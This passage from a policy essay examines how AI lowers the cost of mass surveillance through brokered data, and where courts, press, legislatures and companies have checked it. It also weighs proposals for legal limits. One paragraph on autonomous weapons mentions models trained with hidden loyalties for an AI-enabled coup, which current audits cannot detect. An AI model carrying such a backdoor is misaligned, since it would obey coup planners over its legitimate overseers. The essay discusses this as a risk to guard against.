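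Amodei calls this the data broker loophole and points out that it existed before AI. AI reduces the labour needed to exploit it. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following everyone would have taken too many officers. If an analyst needed an hour to read what brokers sell about one person, reading the files of 340 million Americans would take 170,000 analysts a full year, more staff than the Stasi had.

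A language model removes most of that work. If each file contained 100,000 tokens and a model read a million tokens for $1, reading the whole population's files would cost $34 million, about as much as ICE agreed to pay for ImmigrationOS. The model could also infer details that nobody sold, such as a person's religion, illness or politics, by combining a location with a purchase and a subscription. No single record in the file needed a warrant, and the law mostly doesn't count combining them as a search.

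Bulk analysis also reverses the order of suspicion and search. To get a warrant, the police must first suspect someone and convince a judge, but with bulk analysis they look at everybody first and use the software's output as the reason to suspect someone. In the earlier example of ten threats among a million people, only one flagged person in a thousand was a real threat. No judge should accept those odds as probable cause, but an agency can put the flagged people on a list for extra questions at the airport without asking a judge.

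### Where the checks worked and where they failed

| Check | A case where it worked | A case where it failed | In China or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | British judges ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully | The D.C. Circuit upheld the label on Anthropic | Russian courts upheld about 90 percent of appealed verdicts in cases with surveillance evidence |
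| Press | Reports about the storage of Palestinians' phone calls led Microsoft to act in 2025 | ICE kept using Mobile Fortify after the press exposed it | Public complaints led to an inquiry into Henan's health codes, but officials detain reporters |
| Elected bodies | San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019 | The US Senate never voted on a House bill against buying data without a warrant | Voters cannot remove the rulers |
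| Refusal by companies | Microsoft cut an Israeli intelligence unit off from some services | The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months | Companies must censor their own platforms |

In the Microsoft case, the press and the company both acted as checks on the military. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and withdrew some services the next month. But the unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon, so the withdrawal may have done little more than inconvenience it.

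The British case also had a limited effect. The judges objected that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police wrote more detailed rules, and use of the technology then spread. Courts achieved less in Moscow, where the authorities kept using the cameras even after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems: Xinjiang's platform, Moscow's Sfera, Israel's Lavender, Flock's cameras, the British vans, and an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud. They traced each from the first idea to its current use and looked for features that help authorities coerce people or avoid oversight. Bernard reports that they found such features in all six. Four systems followed a security crisis, and four were first developed by private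 companies or public-private partnerships. Preventive repression appeared mainly in the Chinese and Russian systems, while the more typical problem in the American and Israeli ones was formal safeguards that did little.

The researchers could learn more about the technical design of Xinjiang's platform than about Flock's cameras. This was partly luck, because Human Rights Watch had obtained the Xinjiang app and had it reverse-engineered.

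The study is better at showing how such systems go wrong than how often. The researchers chose systems that already worried people and for which they could find enough information, so they were likely to find problems in every one. Six cases also can't show whether democracies misuse AI less than autocracies do. But Amsterdam tested its program, found it biased and no better than its own staff, and dropped it in 2023, while nothing similar happened in Xinjiang.

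These checks are weakening in the United States. The Gothenburg researchers downgraded the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy for 2025. Congressional constraints on the president declined most sharply, while their measures of elections held fairly steady. The loss of those constraints matters for premise 3, the claim that autocracies gain more from AI, because its defenders rely on constraints that operate between elections. Voters can punish a president for a surveillance programme only after learning about it, and they may have to wait four years to do so.

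Competition with China explains only part of democracies' use of military and police AI. Deterring an attack on Taiwan doesn't require ICE to scan faces in Chicago, and Britain's facial recognition vans have nothing to do with the race for better models. But rivalry and war do weaken the checks on government use of AI. In April the appeals court weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the military's need for AI during an active conflict, and sided with the military. In a long race with China, governments could make that argument every year.

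### Limits that democracies could adopt

The most developed proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to demand. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. Opponents said it would be absurd to deny American police data that advertisers and foreign spies can buy. But police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, and Congress could also restrict the sale itself. More seriously, the bill wouldn't cover records the government already holds, such as tax and health files.

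To cover those, Congress would have to regulate analysis as well as collection. It could require a judge's approval before an agency searches pooled databases for a named American, or before software ranks people by suspicion. Security officials object that this would delay them when they are trying to stop an attack. That objection influenced the House in April 2024, when a proposal to require a warrant to search for Americans' messages in data collected for foreign intelligence failed on a 212 to 212 vote. An exception for emergencies, with a judge reviewing each use afterwards, would address much of the concern if officials didn't declare emergencies routinely.

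The European Union has gone further in restricting facial recognition. Since February 2025 its AI Act has barred police from using it live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. Critics think the exceptions are too wide. The Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

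Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should have authority over fully autonomous weapons. A legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. However, enemy hackers would target an off switch, and a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive the signal. Training avoids both problems, but nobody can yet reliably check a model for hidden loyalties, which someone planning an AI-enabled coup would want to install.

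He would also ban fully autonomous weapons from use at home, including by police. This would hardly weaken a democracy against a foreign army. A president ready to seize power would ignore the ban, but it could still help earlier by giving officials and suppliers a legal reason to refuse when somebody tried to buy such weapons for domestic use.

Amodei also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A small business fighting a regulator might benefit a lot. The rule would be hard to apply to secret models, and somebody would have to pay for the access. Anthropic would also profit from a rule that increased demand for its best models, which is a reason to look closely at the details.

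Sania and colleagues want safeguards built into the software, because written rules tend to fail when an agency finds a new use for a system. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes building them in risky for an American supplier, because the majority read the 2018 law as letting the secretary treat a restriction the Pentagon dislikes as a supply chain risk.

Congress could remove that risk by writing the restrictions into law for every supplier. No company would then have the private veto that Thayer objects to, and none could win a contract by being the first to drop its restrictions. But getting Congress to act is difficult. Senators introduced the bill on bought data in 2021, when language models were far less capable, and it still isn't law.
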